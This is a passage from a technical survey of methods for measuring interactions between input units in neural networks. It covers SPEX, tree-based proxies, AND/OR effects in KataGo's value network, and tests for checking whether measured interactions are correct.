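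3. Decode the pattern. If T were a single unit out of 1,000, ten flips would be enough, one for each binary digit of the unit's number. For larger sets, SPEX takes the flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communication. The basic decoder finds T if its number of units plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.
4. Do all this for three independent draws of the random groups. Subtract every coefficient found from the sums that contain it in all three draws. Some sums that contained two large coefficients now contain one, so decode again, and stop when nothing new appears.

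The result is a short formula that predicts the output for any mask. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its sum in one draw, and about a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of three draws. The subtraction in step 4 can recover coefficients that are never alone.

With these settings, SPEX uses 31,488 masks for 93 to 215 units and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 units. There is no reason to use it on small inputs, since 10 units have only 1,024 possible masks. For 196 patches, testing every pair with everything else present takes fewer runs than SPEX, but it covers only pairs and only that one context. For a thousand units, SPEX takes far fewer runs than the pair test, which needs half a million.

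Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted a network's output on 10,000 random masks. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average output. The texts were film reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, DROP and HotpotQA, with words as units in the first two and sentences in the third:

| Texts | Units | SPEX | Best single-unit method | Best interaction index they could compute |
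|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

According to the abstract, SPEX improves on single-unit methods by up to 20%. For inputs of 64 units or more, the difference in R² ranges from 0.04 to 0.24. SPEX did about as well as the older interaction indices where those were feasible, but it also worked on much longer texts.

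With hundreds of units, nearly all random masks keep about half of the input, so a high R² on them is little evidence that the estimates of v(N), v(∅) or v({u}) are accurate. It is safer to measure those values directly by running the network. Converting coefficients to interaction effects also multiplies errors by 2^|S| for a set S, so an error of 0.01 in one coefficient becomes 0.32 in the interaction effect of a five-unit set.

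In one case study, two small language models answered a question about an altered trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. The correct answer was "true", meaning that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini was wrong 92.1% of the time. The formula contained a negative four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which would be consistent with the model having memorised the original puzzle.

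For Llama 3.2 3B, the formula gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched yet. This was surprising because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. This result is better evidence than the four-way interaction, for which they report no such test.

### Letting a tree model learn from the masks

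Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by training a proxy that takes little compute to run. The method runs the network on random masks and fits the proxy, gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees), to predict the output given which units are present. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the network again, and keeps the largest. An optional last step refits these coefficients to the network's outputs.

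The researchers report that this method predicts as accurately as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Running time fell less, by a factor of about three for a small text model and five for CLIP. For film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the full set from the trees.

Trees suit the task if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a set comes with large coefficients for its subsets. A tree grows by choosing one unit at a time, so each unit must show some importance before the tree can find the combination. Butler and colleagues tested for hierarchy on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. For the sets with the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the subsets with one unit fewer were also among the largest.

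Much of this hierarchy may come from the Fourier transform itself. The product x₁x₂x₃ has one three-way interaction and no effects of single units or pairs, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/8, so it would score 100% on the hierarchy measure. The finding still supports the use of trees, but it doesn't show that networks build large interactions out of smaller ones.

The trees work less well when the hierarchy is missing. If the score is 1 when exactly one of two units is present and 0 otherwise, neither unit changes the average output, so a first split on either one does not improve the tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees perform worse on functions with few interactions and no hierarchy.

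Thies and colleagues address two other weaknesses in ProxySHAP. Extracting Fourier coefficients takes time that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so they compute the interaction indices directly from the leaves, which takes polynomial time. ProxySPEX also reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the network. ProxySHAP can correct for this by splitting the index into two parts:

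index of v = index of the trees + index of (v − trees)

The first part is exact. SHAP-IQ estimates the second, and its error is smaller here because the trees already account for most of the output.

However, the correction can make the estimates worse. For Shapley interactions of up to k units, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units. With more units, the number of runs should be far larger than n^(k−1), which in their experiments meant more than 10,000 runs for medium-sized inputs. They use the same masks to fit the trees and to estimate the correction, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to their procedure. Across 54 data sets, they report lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. One explanation of SigLIP-2, a network that matches images with texts, took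 only 2,048 runs.

Kim and Lee instead speed up the arithmetic done after the network has run. To compute Faith-Shap, the exact mode of shapiq builds a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, which would take about 9 terabytes for 20 units. The correction that Faith-Shap adds to each interaction effect depends on the sizes of the sets involved, not on which units they contain. Kim and Lee can therefore process one unit at a time and track only two counts, using a compact format called a tensor train. Their program computes Faith-Shap for 20 units in under 10 seconds and is up to 85 times as fast as shapiq. It still needs all 1,048,576 network outputs, which would take almost three hours to produce at 100 inputs per second.

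### Do only a few interactions matter?

SPEX and ProxySPEX depend on sparsity, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without it. Both papers cite a 2024 sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues, which depends on the three conditions described earlier about the network's derivatives and its behaviour on masked inputs. The proof is about interaction effects, whereas SPEX needs sparse Fourier coefficients. Sparse interaction effects can also give sparse Fourier coefficients if each interaction involves few units. An effect of five units spreads over at most 32 Fourier coefficients, while an effect of 20 units spreads over about a million.

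The number of nonzero terms can differ greatly between descriptions. With baseline 0, a product of ten inputs, each equal to 1, has one interaction effect but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. If a function depends only on whether an even or odd number of ten units is present, it has at most two nonzero Fourier coefficients but over a thousand interaction effects.

The baseline matters as much. If it is 0.5 instead of 0, the same product of ten inputs has 1,024 interaction effects of about 0.001 each. Together they make up the whole output, but any reasonable threshold would discard all of them. Saying that a network has "about 100 interactions" therefore means little without the baseline, the type of coefficient, the threshold and the accuracy of the resulting predictions.

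The published counts also need careful reading. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX found 370 nonzero coefficients on average, with an R² of 1.00. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it found 82, with an R² of 0.71. Long reviews are unlikely to involve fewer interactions than short ones, so SPEX probably missed many small coefficients in the long reviews, which would account for at least part of the remaining 29% of the variance. On the DROP questions, it left between 33% and 52% of the variance unexplained. A few interactions do explain a large part of the output in these tests, but an interaction's absence from SPEX's list isn't evidence that the network lacks it.

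An analyst can check sparsity for a particular input by leaving some masks out of the fit and comparing predicted with real outputs on them, separately for masks that keep few, about half and nearly all of the units. If the predictions are poor when nearly all units are kept, the formula shouldn't be used to explain the complete input, even if the overall R² is high.

### Searching from large blocks to small ones

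Another way to save runs is to start with large blocks of the input. For a target u and a block B of other units, the second difference is

[v(N) − v(N \ {u})] − [v(N \ B) − v(N \ (B+u))]

This equals the sum of all interaction effects that involve u and at least one unit in B. If the result is large, the analyst splits B in half and tests each half. If u interacts with only one of 1,024 other units, ten rounds of halving find that unit in 42 runs, compared with 2,050 for the complete screen.

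Models that predict gene activity from DNA are a natural application, because their inputs are long and the relevant elements can lie far apart. In CREME, Toneyan and Koo (2024) shuffle the DNA around a gene to measure how much the prediction depends on it. This treats the gene as one large unit and its surroundings as another, with shuffled DNA as the baseline. The resulting change in the prediction combines the surroundings' own effect with their interaction with the gene. Separating the two would also require predictions with only the gene shuffled and with both shuffled.

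A single shuffled sequence may happen to contain a pattern that matters, so Nagai and colleagues recommend averaging over many random backgrounds. They also distinguish removing an element, which tests whether it is necessary, from inserting it into random sequences, which tests whether it is sufficient. These experiments correspond to the removal effect and the own effect, respectively. An element with a backup elsewhere can be sufficient without being necessary, so an analyst who only removes elements would miss it.

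Block searches can miss interactions that cancel out. If u has an interaction of +2 with one unit in a block and −2 with another, the block's second difference is 0, and the search discards both partners. Repeating the search with a different division into blocks reduces this risk, since the two units may fall into separate blocks. Removing half of the input at once can also produce an input far from the training data, so the partners found this way need checking one by one with the rest of the input in place.

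## Interactions between ten stones: the KataGo studies

With ten units, an analyst can run the network on all 1,024 combinations of kept and removed units instead of estimating interactions from a sample of masks. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou and colleagues do this for ten stones at a time on the value network of KataGo, an open-source Go program that has beaten top human players. They want to find whole shapes that the network relies on and teach them to people, whereas Ling and colleagues looked for the partners of a single new stone.

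### Ten stones and 1,024 boards

KataGo first plays against itself to produce a position on a full-size board. The researchers choose five white and five black stones as the units and leave all other stones in place. For each subset S of these ten, they remove the stones not in S, run the value network, and convert White's estimated chance of winning into log-odds to get the output score v(S). A score of 0 means White has a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%.

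Because the background stones stay on the board, v(∅) is the score of the position without the ten chosen stones, not of an empty board. If a chosen stone works together with a background stone, their interaction counts as part of the chosen stone's own effect, since the background stone is never absent. The analysis also leaves out most pairs of stones. On a board with 40 stones, the ten chosen ones form only 45 of the 780 pairs. Analysing all 40 this way would take about a trillion runs.

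### Fitting AND and OR effects

Zhou and colleagues use Li and Zhang's combination of AND and OR effects, which splits each output into two parts:

v_and(S) = ½v(S) + p_S

v_or(S) = ½v(S) − p_S

They compute AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. They then choose the 1,024 numbers p_S that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects.

In simple cases, this criterion selects the expected description. It gives a single OR effect if either of two stones is enough to produce the score, and a single AND effect if both are needed.

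The criterion doesn't determine a unique description even in a simpler case. Suppose two stones each add 1 to the score regardless of the other. The natural description is two own effects of 1, but one AND effect of 1 and one OR effect of 1 give the same outputs, because either stone alone triggers only the OR effect and both together trigger both effects. The total size is 2 either way, so the criterion doesn't favour the description with no interactions over the one with two, and the result can depend on where the optimisation starts.

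The researchers also let the fit change each output by up to 0.38, to absorb noise that the alternating sums would otherwise magnify. An increase of 0.38 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 59%. The AND effect of all ten stones combines 1,024 outputs and includes half of each output's adjustment, so the adjustments alone can change it by up to 195.

Zhou and colleagues set the limit of 0.38 at 1% of the average strength of the strongest 1% of effects before fitting, so that average must have been 38. As a score for a position, 38 would mean that White loses about once in 32 quadrillion games. Effects this large come from adding and subtracting hundreds of outputs that don't cancel, so they can't be read as the value of a shape.

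*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* reports that fitted effects are sparser than plain AND effects, so the number of interactions found depends partly on the fitting method. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models.

### Boards with too many stones of one colour

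Most of the interactions that Zhou and colleagues first found in KataGo involved many stones. They attribute this to saturation in the average score, which rises and then flattens out as White's surplus among the ten stones grows. Real games have similar numbers of white and black stones, so the network was trained on few boards where one colour has many more.

Flattening by itself produces interactions among many stones. Suppose the score is simply the number of white stones present, but never more than 2. For five white stones, the AND effects are:

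| Stones in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such sets | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Effect of each set | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

All 16 sets of three or more stones have an effect, and the largest set has the strongest one, although only the number of stones matters and not their shape. (The paper's own proof is wrong. It approximates the curve by a quadratic and claims that the squared terms can't cancel, but they cancel exactly in every set of three or more stones. The conclusion survives because a curve that levels off is not a quadratic.)

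To correct for saturation, the researchers subtract a number that depends only on the surplus:

u(S) = v(S) − a_k

where k is the number of white stones in S minus the number of black ones. Each of the eleven values a_k starts as the average score of all boards with that surplus, and the fit then adjusts it together with the other numbers. In the example above, this would remove all the spurious interactions.

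The correction can also remove real effects. If each white stone adds 1 to the score and each black stone subtracts 1, the score is the surplus k plus a constant. Setting a_k to the same value makes u zero on every board. The total size of the effects is then zero, the smallest possible, so the fit would give all ten stones an effect of zero. The sum of all the effects is still right, because the board with all ten stones and the board with none both have a surplus of 0. But the own effect of every white stone changes by a₀ − a₁, so the uncorrected scores are the right source for own effects.

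Zhou and colleagues also propose a penalty on the 386 sets of six to ten stones. In the printed formula, it makes a large set's AND effect count six times as much as a small set's and its OR effect twice as much. They present the penalty as optional and don't make clear which of their later results include it. The revised method found much weaker interactions among many stones than the original method did, as one would expect from a method designed to suppress them.

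The argument for the penalty is that large shapes rarely recur in other games, so they are of little use to a learner. Results from other kinds of network fit this. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, trained a second copy of a network on the test data and checked which interactions from the first copy reappeared. Measured by strength, more than 70% of the single-unit effects reappeared, but only 32.75% of the six-unit effects did. This is a good reason to teach small shapes first, but it doesn't show that KataGo evaluates a given position through small shapes. If KataGo doesn't, the penalty makes this harder to notice.

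### How many interactions remain

Before the correction for saturation, 80–85% of the AND and OR effects were negligible. With the revised method, more than 90% were small across 50 positions. A single position still had about 100 to 250 salient interactions out of 2,046 possible.

Zhou and colleagues call an interaction salient if it is more than 15% as strong as the strongest one in the same position. One very strong interaction can therefore raise the threshold above many substantial ones. If the strongest effect were 10, an effect of 1.4 would count as negligible, although it could move an even position to an 80% chance of White winning.

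Go appears to need more interactions than other tasks. Zhang and colleagues found averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input in networks for images, text and 3D shapes, with nine or ten units each, though the thresholds for salience may not be comparable. Their proof that interactions should be sparse assumes that the average output rises as more units are present. There is no reason to expect White's score to rise as stones are added, because half of them are black. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions of the earlier sparsity proofs are hard to verify for KataGo, so they measure sparsity directly.

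They also show that the sum of the effects closely matches the network's output on all 1,024 boards. But this sum includes all the effects, not just the 100 to 250 salient ones, so apart from the noise adjustments the match follows from the algebra. A test of sparsity would have to leave out the weak effects. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on their own networks, and the 100 strongest effects predicted the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

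### Scoring a group of stones

A player can't learn much from a list of 250 interactions. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for groups of stones that occur together in many of them. If {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8} are all salient, they treat stones 1, 3 and 8 as a common shape. The score of a group S comes from Zheng and colleagues:

φ(S) = Σ |S| / |T| × [I_and(T) + I_or(T)], summed over all sets T that contain every unit in S

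A stone's Shapley value includes an equal share of every interaction that involves the stone. The group score adds up the members' shares of only those interactions that involve the whole group. Subtracting the group score from the sum of the members' Shapley values therefore leaves their shares of the interactions that involve only some of the members, including each member's own effect. Zheng and colleagues prove this identity, which Zhou and colleagues print with the opposite sign.

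For the three-unit example from the earlier sections, described by AND effects only, the scores are:

| Group | Sum of the members' Shapley values | Shapley value if the group is a single unit | Group score φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| ac | 2 | 2.5 | −2 |
| bc | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| abc | 4 | 4 | −3 |

The score of ab is I(ab) plus two thirds of I(abc), or 4 − 2 = 2. The other 2 in the sum of Shapley values is a's own effect, which is 1, plus b's half of I(bc), which is 2/2 = 1.

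In the last row, the three units together raise the output by 4, but their group score is −3 because it leaves out the effects of smaller sets within the group. The group score φ(S) measures how much the output depends on interactions that need all of S. It is easy to misread as the joint effect of the stones in S, which is v(S) − v(∅) or v(N) − v(N \ S).

The group score also doesn't solve the problem Zheng and colleagues start from, that merging "rain" and "-ing" into one unit changes their score. Suppose a model has a single AND effect of 1 for the five tokens "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs". The Shapley values of the first two add up to 2/5, and so does their group score. If "raining" is one unit, there are only four units, and its Shapley value is 1/4. No interaction here involves just part of the word, so partial interactions can't explain the difference.

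A more serious problem for Go is that the group score depends on the AND-OR split. For two stones that each add 1 to the network's output and don't interact, the group score is 0 if the fit returns two own effects, and 2 if it returns one AND effect and one OR effect. The outputs and the total size of the effects are the same in both cases.

### What professional players made of the scores

With guidance from professional players, Zhou and colleagues marked 50 groups of stones and computed their scores. A positive score is meant to favour White. According to a footnote, the players also co-wrote the paper, so their comments are not an independent assessment.

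Some scores matched the players' judgement. In one game, the group {1, 3, 8} scored higher than {1, 2, 3, 8}, and the players agreed that stone 2 was a wasted move once the other three were in place. In another, {1, 5, 8} scored higher than {1, 2, 8}. The players explained that stone 5 protected several white stones, while stone 2 had much less value.

However, the comparison in the first game doesn't support the conclusion about stone 2. Suppose stones 1 and 3 have an interaction effect of 2, and stone 2 adds 1 to the network's output whatever else is on the board. The group {1, 3} then scores 2, but {1, 2, 3} scores 0 because no interaction involves all three stones. The group score falls even though stone 2 always helps White. Removing a stone from the position and running the network again is a better way to find out whether it is a wasted move.

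Other scores puzzled the players. In one position, stones {1, 2, 3, 4} scored 1.34, in White's favour, while {1, 2, 3, 9} scored −1.71, in Black's. Each score adds up the effects of 64 sets of stones. The 32 sets that contain all five stones contribute equally to both scores, so the whole difference of 3.05 comes from sets that contain stone 4 or stone 9 but not both. The scores don't show which of these sets matters, so a player can learn little from them.

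An appendix lists more conflicts. In one position, the players thought that two black stones were caught and White was ahead, and couldn't make sense of the scores of two groups that included those stones. In another, adding a black stone to a group raised the group's score for White. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the network rates the stone as a poor move, but the players considered it valuable. This second case may not be a real conflict, since a change in the group's score doesn't measure the value of the added stone.

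Even a real conflict wouldn't show which side is right. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* points out that current Go programs don't play perfectly, and that a perfect network would output only winning chances of 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Does the network treat a group as a unit?

Zheng and colleagues also ask whether a group is a sensible unit in the first place. For a unit i in the group, let A be its share of the interactions that involve the whole group and B the rest of its Shapley value. Their measure is

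R(i) = |A| / (|A| + |B|)

R is close to 1 if the unit acts almost entirely as part of the whole group. A second measure, Q, makes a similar comparison for the whole group and adds up the sizes of the effects, so positive and negative ones can't cancel. For the group ab in the three-unit example, R is 0.5 for both units and Q is 0.75.

To test these measures on known interactions, they trained small networks to reproduce 20 functions, each a weighted sum of products such as x₁x₂x₃. They call a group faithful if the products that involve it contain all of it:

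| Type of group | Products that involve the group | Mean R | Mean Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | All contain the whole group | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Partly faithful | Some contain the whole group, others only part | 0.471 | 0.590 |
| Unfaithful | All contain only part of the group | 0.031 | 0.013 |

The measures clearly separate the three types. This is evidence that the networks had learned the products and that the fit could recover them, despite the ambiguity between descriptions. But a sum of products contains only AND effects, so the test doesn't show whether the fit can recover a mixture of AND and OR effects, which the researchers expect to find in Go.

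They then applied the measures to BERT and LLaMA, two language models they had fine-tuned to rate film reviews, treating ten words of each review as units. The pair "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 in BERT and 0.746 in LLaMA. In BERT, R was 0.690 for "mesmerizing" and 0.677 for "performances". The pair "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", had a Q of 0.425, with R at 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair".

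These results make sense, but the two examples are hand-picked. A score for "blair witch" in the same sentence would have been a more direct comparison, because the explanation for the low score is that the model treats those two words as a unit.

For photographs and handwritten digits, the researchers found that meaningful groups of image regions, such as a horse's head, scored higher than random groups. But the regions in the meaningful groups were also adjacent, and adjacent regions tend to interact more strongly whether or not they form an object. Random groups of adjacent regions would have been a fairer comparison.

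### What a player could learn

Zheng and colleagues repeated the Go analysis with positions after 40 moves of self-play. Professional players chose the ten stones, and five hired experts compared the results with human intuition. The researchers scored both the shapes that players had marked and the sets of stones with the strongest interactions. Including the second group was sensible because players can't mark shapes they don't know. The researchers excluded groups of more than six stones as probable noise, on the experts' advice. The paper adds a_k to the score instead of subtracting it, which is probably a misprint, because a_k is defined as the average score and adding it would make the saturation worse.

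Some of the resulting groups didn't fit the experts' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by reading a few moves ahead, while the network has learned long-term patterns from many more games. This may be right, but they didn't test it against other explanations, such as an error by the network, an important stone left in the background, or an arbitrary choice between AND and OR effects.

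For now, a player could use a surprising score as a reason to examine a position, for example by removing the scored stones or letting KataGo play out the alternatives. Neither study shows that a shape with a high score in one position is worth aiming for in another game. Showing this would require measuring the same shape against many backgrounds.

Zhou and colleagues report no test of learning, although the title of their 2023 paper includes the phrase "let people learn". Zheng and colleagues report only that the experts said they had learned something new. Neither group tested whether studying the scores made players better at judging new positions, or even at predicting KataGo's evaluation of them.

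## Testing whether the measured interactions are right

A surprising interaction may come from a mistake in the code, the choice of baseline, a quirk of one trained network, or a real effect that people had overlooked. An analyst can usually tell these apart by testing the calculation first and considering human opinion last.

### Planted interactions

The first test is to run the method on a function with known interactions. For methods based on masking, a formula can take the network's place. A few small functions catch many mistakes. With all inputs equal to 1 and baseline 0, the correct answers are:

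| Planted function | Own effects | Interaction effects | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 and 1 | 0 | Reporting interactions where there are none |
| x₁x₂ | 0 and 0 | 1 | Putting part of an interaction into single-unit terms |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 and 1 | −1 | Missing redundancy |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0 | 1 and 1 | −2 | Discarding units that have no effect on average |
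| x₁x₂(1 − x₃) | all 0 | 1 for units 1 and 2, −1 for all three | Testing pairs only with everything else present |

Averaged indices have different correct values, so the analyst has to work those out from the index's definition.

Methods that use gradients or activations must be tested on an actual network. A hand-built one, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is safest, because a network trained on a planted function may have learned another function that fits the training data equally well. Suppose the planted function is x₁x₂x₃, but x₃ is 1 in every training example where x₁ and x₂ are both 1. A network that computes x₁x₂ then makes no training errors. It has a pair interaction of 1 and no three-way interaction, the reverse of the planted function, so a method that describes this network correctly would fail the test.

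To rule this out, the analyst can compare the trained network with the planted function on every masked input the method uses. If each output is within 0.01 of the correct value, the interaction effect of three units is off by at most 0.08.

*A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on simulated DNA sequences that contained known motifs, the short patterns to which proteins bind. The usual procedure, which scores every base and then clusters the high-scoring stretches, recovered many of the relevant motifs. But in both simulated and real data, it also returned many duplicates and patterns that matched no relevant motif. ARGMINN, a network the researchers designed, did better. However, this comparison changes the network as well as the method, and some of the extra patterns may be ones that a conventional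 network had actually learned.

### Masks left out of the fit

The next test uses the network the analyst wants to explain. It compares predicted and actual outputs on masked inputs that were not used in the fit, as Kang and colleagues did for SPEX. A high R² here is weaker evidence that the measured interactions are right than it seems.

For example, suppose each of ten units adds 1 to the score, and units 1 and 2 together add another 1. If each unit is present half the time, the best formula without interactions has an R² of 0.98. A formula that includes the interaction with the wrong sign still reaches 0.92. The effects of single units account for nearly all the variance, so R² hardly depends on whether the interaction is right.

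Testing the formula on held-out second differences solves this problem. The analyst compares the actual and predicted second differences for a pair of units in a new context, so the two units' separate effects cancel. In the example, the second difference is 1 in every context, while the two faulty formulas predict 0 and −1.

Kang and colleagues also used each method to choose the r units whose removal should change the output most, then removed those units and measured the actual change. On the smaller inputs, SPEX did better than every other method on both sets of reading-comprehension questions and about as well as the second-order indices on film reviews. On larger inputs, it did better than the single-unit methods, the only alternatives feasible at that size. This test can expose overestimated effects, because it checks the largest change each method predicts. However, a method can do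 well by finding units with strong individual effects, whether or not they interact.

Neither test can distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same outputs, such as the AND and OR versions of the three-unit example. The results also apply only to the baseline the analyst used for masking.

### Other baselines, samples and training seeds

Repeating the analysis shows how much the result depends on arbitrary choices. What a disagreement means depends on what changed between the repeats.

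If the analyst draws new masks and the result changes, the estimate is too noisy and needs more runs. Changing the baseline also changes v(S), so two baselines can give different results that may both be correct. A claim that two units interact "in the network" is safer if it holds under every baseline that makes sense for the data.

Retraining the network from another random seed gives a different network, and its interactions may really be different. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared single-unit maps across seeds and found an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. The correlation was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task where one would expect only a few relevant segments.

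The study relates this to implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. But two accurate networks can compute different functions, particularly on masked inputs. The analyst can measure a few second differences directly in both networks to find out whether the networks differ or only their explanations do.

*Signal or noise?* also gives a medical example of what single-unit maps leave out. If a map highlights the T-wave, the network could be using the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which runs from the start of an earlier wave to the end of the T-wave. To use the interval, the network has to combine information from two places.

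Correlated inputs make disagreement between seeds more likely. If two inputs always agree in the training data, one network may use only the first and another only the second, with equal accuracy. Any single ranking of the two inputs is then wrong for at least one network, unless it leaves them tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to each network, stable across networks and complete, meaning without ties. Software has checked the proof, but the proof doesn't show how often trained networks differ in this way.

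### Randomised weights

A method that gives the same answer for a trained network and for one with random weights can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018. In one, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared the method's maps for that network with its maps for a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed.

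For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores when comparing maps. The rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Integrated Gradients multiplies slopes by the input values, so the map partly reproduces the input image. Interaction scores that also multiply by input values, such as Integrated Hessians, may have the same problem, so it is better to keep their signs when comparing them.

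Later papers weakened the case for ranking methods by this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. Its modified test uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. The saliency map should highlight that object for a network trained on the task and look different for a random network. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this modified test.

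*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method that returned random numbers would get close to the best possible score on this test. The score improves as the maps before and after randomisation become less similar, and the usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between them, which is zero for two unrelated noise maps.

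Randomising only the upper layers can also leave much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If an input has no effect on what the lower layers pass up, it has no effect on the output whatever the upper layers do, and a good explanation should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, because skip connections carried much of the signal past the randomised layer.

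Their occlusion test replaced image regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test. LRP passes contributions back through the layers, much like the rule in the 2019 Go method. The randomisation test had ranked these methods in nearly the opposite order.

The test is therefore useful for rejecting a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is right. It is almost redundant for interactions defined by masking, because these depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. It is more useful for methods with their own backward rules, including the 2019 Go method. The analyst should first check that randomisation has substantially changed v(S) on the masks being used.

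A more demanding version, modeled on the two-object test, would be to train one network on f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and another on f₂ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, with all 16 combinations of inputs in the training data. The method should identify unit 1's partner as unit 2 in the first network and unit 3 in the second, and a method that measured only noise would fail to do so.

### Editing the input

Once an analyst has identified a partner that interacts with the target unit, they can predict the target's effect when that partner is removed. In the running three-unit example, a and c have a second difference of −3 when b is present, so removing c should raise the removal effect of a from 2 to 5. If the −3 was calculated from the same four outputs used to check this prediction, the check only repeats the measurement. Testing the interaction requires a different edit, such as rewording the sentence without "not",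 or moving the stone to a point where it can't help the target.

The analyst should write down the prediction before editing the claimed partner. They should also make the same edit to a control unit that isn't a claimed partner but has a similar effect on its own and is equally far from the target. If editing the control changes the target's effect just as much, the test doesn't support singling out the claimed partner.

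In DNA, a natural way to edit the input is to mutate a single base. Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, studied a network that recognises where a cell starts translating a sequence into protein. They took 1,195 sequences with a start site that the network had classified correctly, and changed each of 200 bases into each of the three alternatives. Of these 717,000 mutations, 18,682 (2.6%) flipped the prediction to "no start site". They then checked whether the highest score in each attribution map fell on the mutated codon, the group of three bases that contained the mutation. For mutations close to the start site, they accepted a highest score anywhere in that short region.

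| Method | All flipping mutations | New stop codons | Other mutations after the start site |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 45.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.3% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36.4% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Deconvolution | 27.8% | 60.2% | 1.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

The methods give widely different results for the same network and the same sequences. Each of these mutations had changed the network's output, so a failure to learn the biology can't explain the misses. Some misses may still not be errors in the method, because a weak mutation can flip a prediction that was already borderline, and a correct map would then have its highest score elsewhere. This could account for part of the last column.

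A stop codon, which ends translation, is three particular bases in a row, such as TAA. A network must combine three inputs to recognise one, but these maps only show where the codon is. Running the network on all eight combinations of original and replaced bases would measure how the three interact.

Sarpong and Commey report that different evaluations on the same benchmarks also lead to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Therefore, even if a method does well on one published benchmark, the interactions it measures in the network being studied still need to be tested.

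### Agreement with people

Human judgement comes last because it measures plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems to people) rather than faithfulness. If a network classifies hockey photographs by the skates, an explanation that highlights the puck would be plausible but wrong. The ratings that Go players gave to Ling and colleagues' maps have the same limitation.

Kang and colleagues compared interactions with the human labels in HotpotQA, which mark the sentences needed to answer each question. For each method, they calculated the average share of marked sentences in its ten strongest interactions. SPEX scored higher than the third-order Banzhaf and Shapley indices at every number of training masks they tested. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

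That example is impressive, because a text of this length has 341,376 possible triples. The average score is less informative because a "set" with one marked sentence gets full credit, so a method can score well without showing that the model combined any sentences. The labels also mark what a reader needs, while a language model may answer partly from memory.

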